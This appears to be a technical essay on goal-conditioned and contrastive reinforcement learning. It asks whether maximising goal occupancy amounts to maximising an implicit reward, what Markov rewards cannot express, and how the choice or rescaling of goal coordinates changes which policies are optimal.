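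Reward-based algorithms can still help if the reward changes during learning. Suppose the current policy spends 0.8 of its time in A and 0.2 in B. A little more time in B raises the product of the two by 0.8 per unit, while more time in A raises it by only 0.2. The algorithm can use these numbers as temporary rewards. The next policy favours B, so the rewards reverse, and the algorithm averages the occupancies over many rounds. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* shows that changing rewards can solve such problems. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also uses a "pseudo-reward", recalculated from the current policy's estimated occupancy.

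*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists practical uses for these objectives, such as visiting all states and actions as evenly as possible and matching the occupancy of a demonstrator. The C-learning paper says that its predictions could be used for functions of the future-state distribution in general. An agent that predicts its future states could therefore pursue an objective that no fixed reward represents, but C-learning and contrastive RL use their predictions to reach goals, an objective that a reward does represent.

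### Is the equivalent reward the agent's goal?

One interpretation of the equivalence is that contrastive RL maximises a reward that comes from the environment's dynamics instead of from a designer. Another is that the objective is complete without a reward, and the equivalent reward is only a tool for analysing it.

The theorem supports the reward reading because it is exact, so results about reward maximisers also apply to agents that maximise goal occupancy. For example, such an agent never needs to randomise in a finite environment. Bowling and colleagues remark that, if the reward hypothesis is true, any system able to achieve everything we mean by goals must at least implicitly maximise expected reward. *GCHR* (2025) starts with an all-or-nothing reward in its definition of the problem, then rewrites the Q-function in terms of the density of future goals.

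The second reading fits how most papers in this line of work present their methods. The C-learning paper defines both prediction and control without a reward, and Eysenbach and colleagues introduce r_g in the 2022 paper only for analysis. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) describes its environment as "reward-free" and notes that the occupancy it uses is equivalent to the Q-function of an exact-match reward.

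*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of what a task is from the question of which signal can convey it to an agent, and suggests treating reward as an answer to the second. On this account, conveying a task doesn't make a reward the task itself.

Abel and colleagues also show that no reward can express some tasks. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Any direction is acceptable as long as the agent keeps to it. A reward that made all four of these policies optimal would also make changing direction optimal, because the reward for a move can't depend on earlier moves. In small random environments, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, and nearly every setting included sets that no reward could express. This doesn't tell us how often rewards fail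 for tasks that people want, since people don't choose tasks at random.

Rewards can also be translated into goals. For any reward between 0 and 1, we can add a lamp to the environment that is lit in each state with probability equal to that state's reward. The average reward is then the occupancy of "lamp lit", so an agent that maximises the reward is also reaching a goal. If translating goals into rewards proved that contrastive RL is really reward maximisation, the reverse translation would equally prove that reward maximisation is really goal-reaching.

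More than one reward can describe what the agent is maximising. In a finite world with γ = 0.9, an exact-match reward scaled by 1 − γ gives 0.1 when the jump across the ditch succeeds and 0 when it fails, while r_g gives 0.02 either way. The jump succeeds with probability 0.2, so both rewards average 0.02 and the same policies are optimal. But if two histories end just after the jump, one with a landing and the other with a fall, the exact-match reward ranks the successful one higher and r_g ranks them equal. According to Bowling and colleagues' theorem, a preference over histories determines the reward except for its scale. Contrastive RL's objective only ranks policies within one environment, which isn't enough to choose between the two rewards.

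The reward r_g also changes with the environment. If the edge of the ditch becomes slippery and the chance of success falls to 0.1, r_g for the jump falls to 0.01, even though the user still wants the agent on the far side. This is a reason not to equate r_g with the goal, particularly if we define goals before we know the environment's dynamics, as Bowling and colleagues propose.

The reward reading is useful for working out what an optimal agent would do, including which gambles it would take. The prediction reading better describes what a person specifies and what the algorithm computes. Neither guarantees how a trained network will behave. For example, Bastankhah and colleagues explain an exploring agent's behaviour with a different implicit reward, based on learned similarity to the goal.

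### Rescaling and dropping coordinates

A change of units doesn't affect how an agent compares actions for a fixed goal. If the goal specifies the full state, the same is true of any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, because it multiplies the density at the goal by the same factor for every action. It multiplies the marginal density by that factor too, so the optimal critic's score doesn't change.

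A success threshold depends on the units used to measure the state. If a designer counts every state within 5 units of the goal as a success and then converts only the height from centimetres to millimetres, an error in height counts ten times as much as before, so different states count as successes. Rescaling can also affect how well a network trains, even when the ideal choice of action stays the same.

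Dropping coordinates changes the goal itself. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach any given x and z whatever its y. Suppose y is the height of a drone, and two ways of flying give these occupancies:

| | Right place and height | Right place, wrong height | Right place at any height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
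| Fast approach | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The slow approach is better when the goal is the full state, but the fast one is better once the designer drops the height from the goal. *GCHR* defines its goal density this way, by summing over all the states that satisfy the goal. The equivalent reward is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. A designer who chooses the goal map therefore decides which states count as successes, even without writing a reward function.

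Once the designer has dropped a coordinate, the choice of the remaining ones can matter too. Suppose a robot should line up with a door from any distance, and consider two policies:

- The near policy lines up 1 metre away, with a density of 0.3 per metre at zero sideways offset.
- The far policy lines up 3 metres away, with a density of 0.2 per metre.

The near policy is better if the goal is an offset of zero. The designer could instead ask for an angle of zero, which describes the same positions. For small errors, the angle is the offset divided by the distance, so the density becomes 0.3 per radian for the near policy and 0.6 for the far policy, and the far policy is better. An error of one centimetre is a smaller angle from further away, so using the angle gives more weight to distant positions.

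*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) describes a goal by the time needed to reach it from every other state, so the description doesn't depend on the original coordinates. It keeps enough information for an optimal goal-reaching policy and can discard noise that the agent doesn't influence. But it includes the drone's height whether or not the user cares about it, because changing height takes time.

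### The concept of a goal that remains

In C-learning and contrastive RL, a goal consists of a discount factor and a target point in the coordinates the designer kept. Together they rank policies by the discounted time each spends at the target. Other outcomes matter only through their effect on later time at the target.

This ranking is more than a list of optimal policies, because it places arriving late above never arriving, but it still leaves out many distinctions. Abel and colleagues discuss a small grid with a goal square and a fire, and object that the task of reaching the goal as quickly as possible doesn't distinguish between walking into the fire and standing at the start forever. Occupancy doesn't either if every move works as intended, because both policies spend no time at the goal.

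A target point also does not specify a second-best outcome. Abel and colleagues describe a task in which the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty. If the final goal becomes unreachable, an agent with only that goal has no reason to go to the subgoal, because every remaining option gives the final goal an occupancy of zero.
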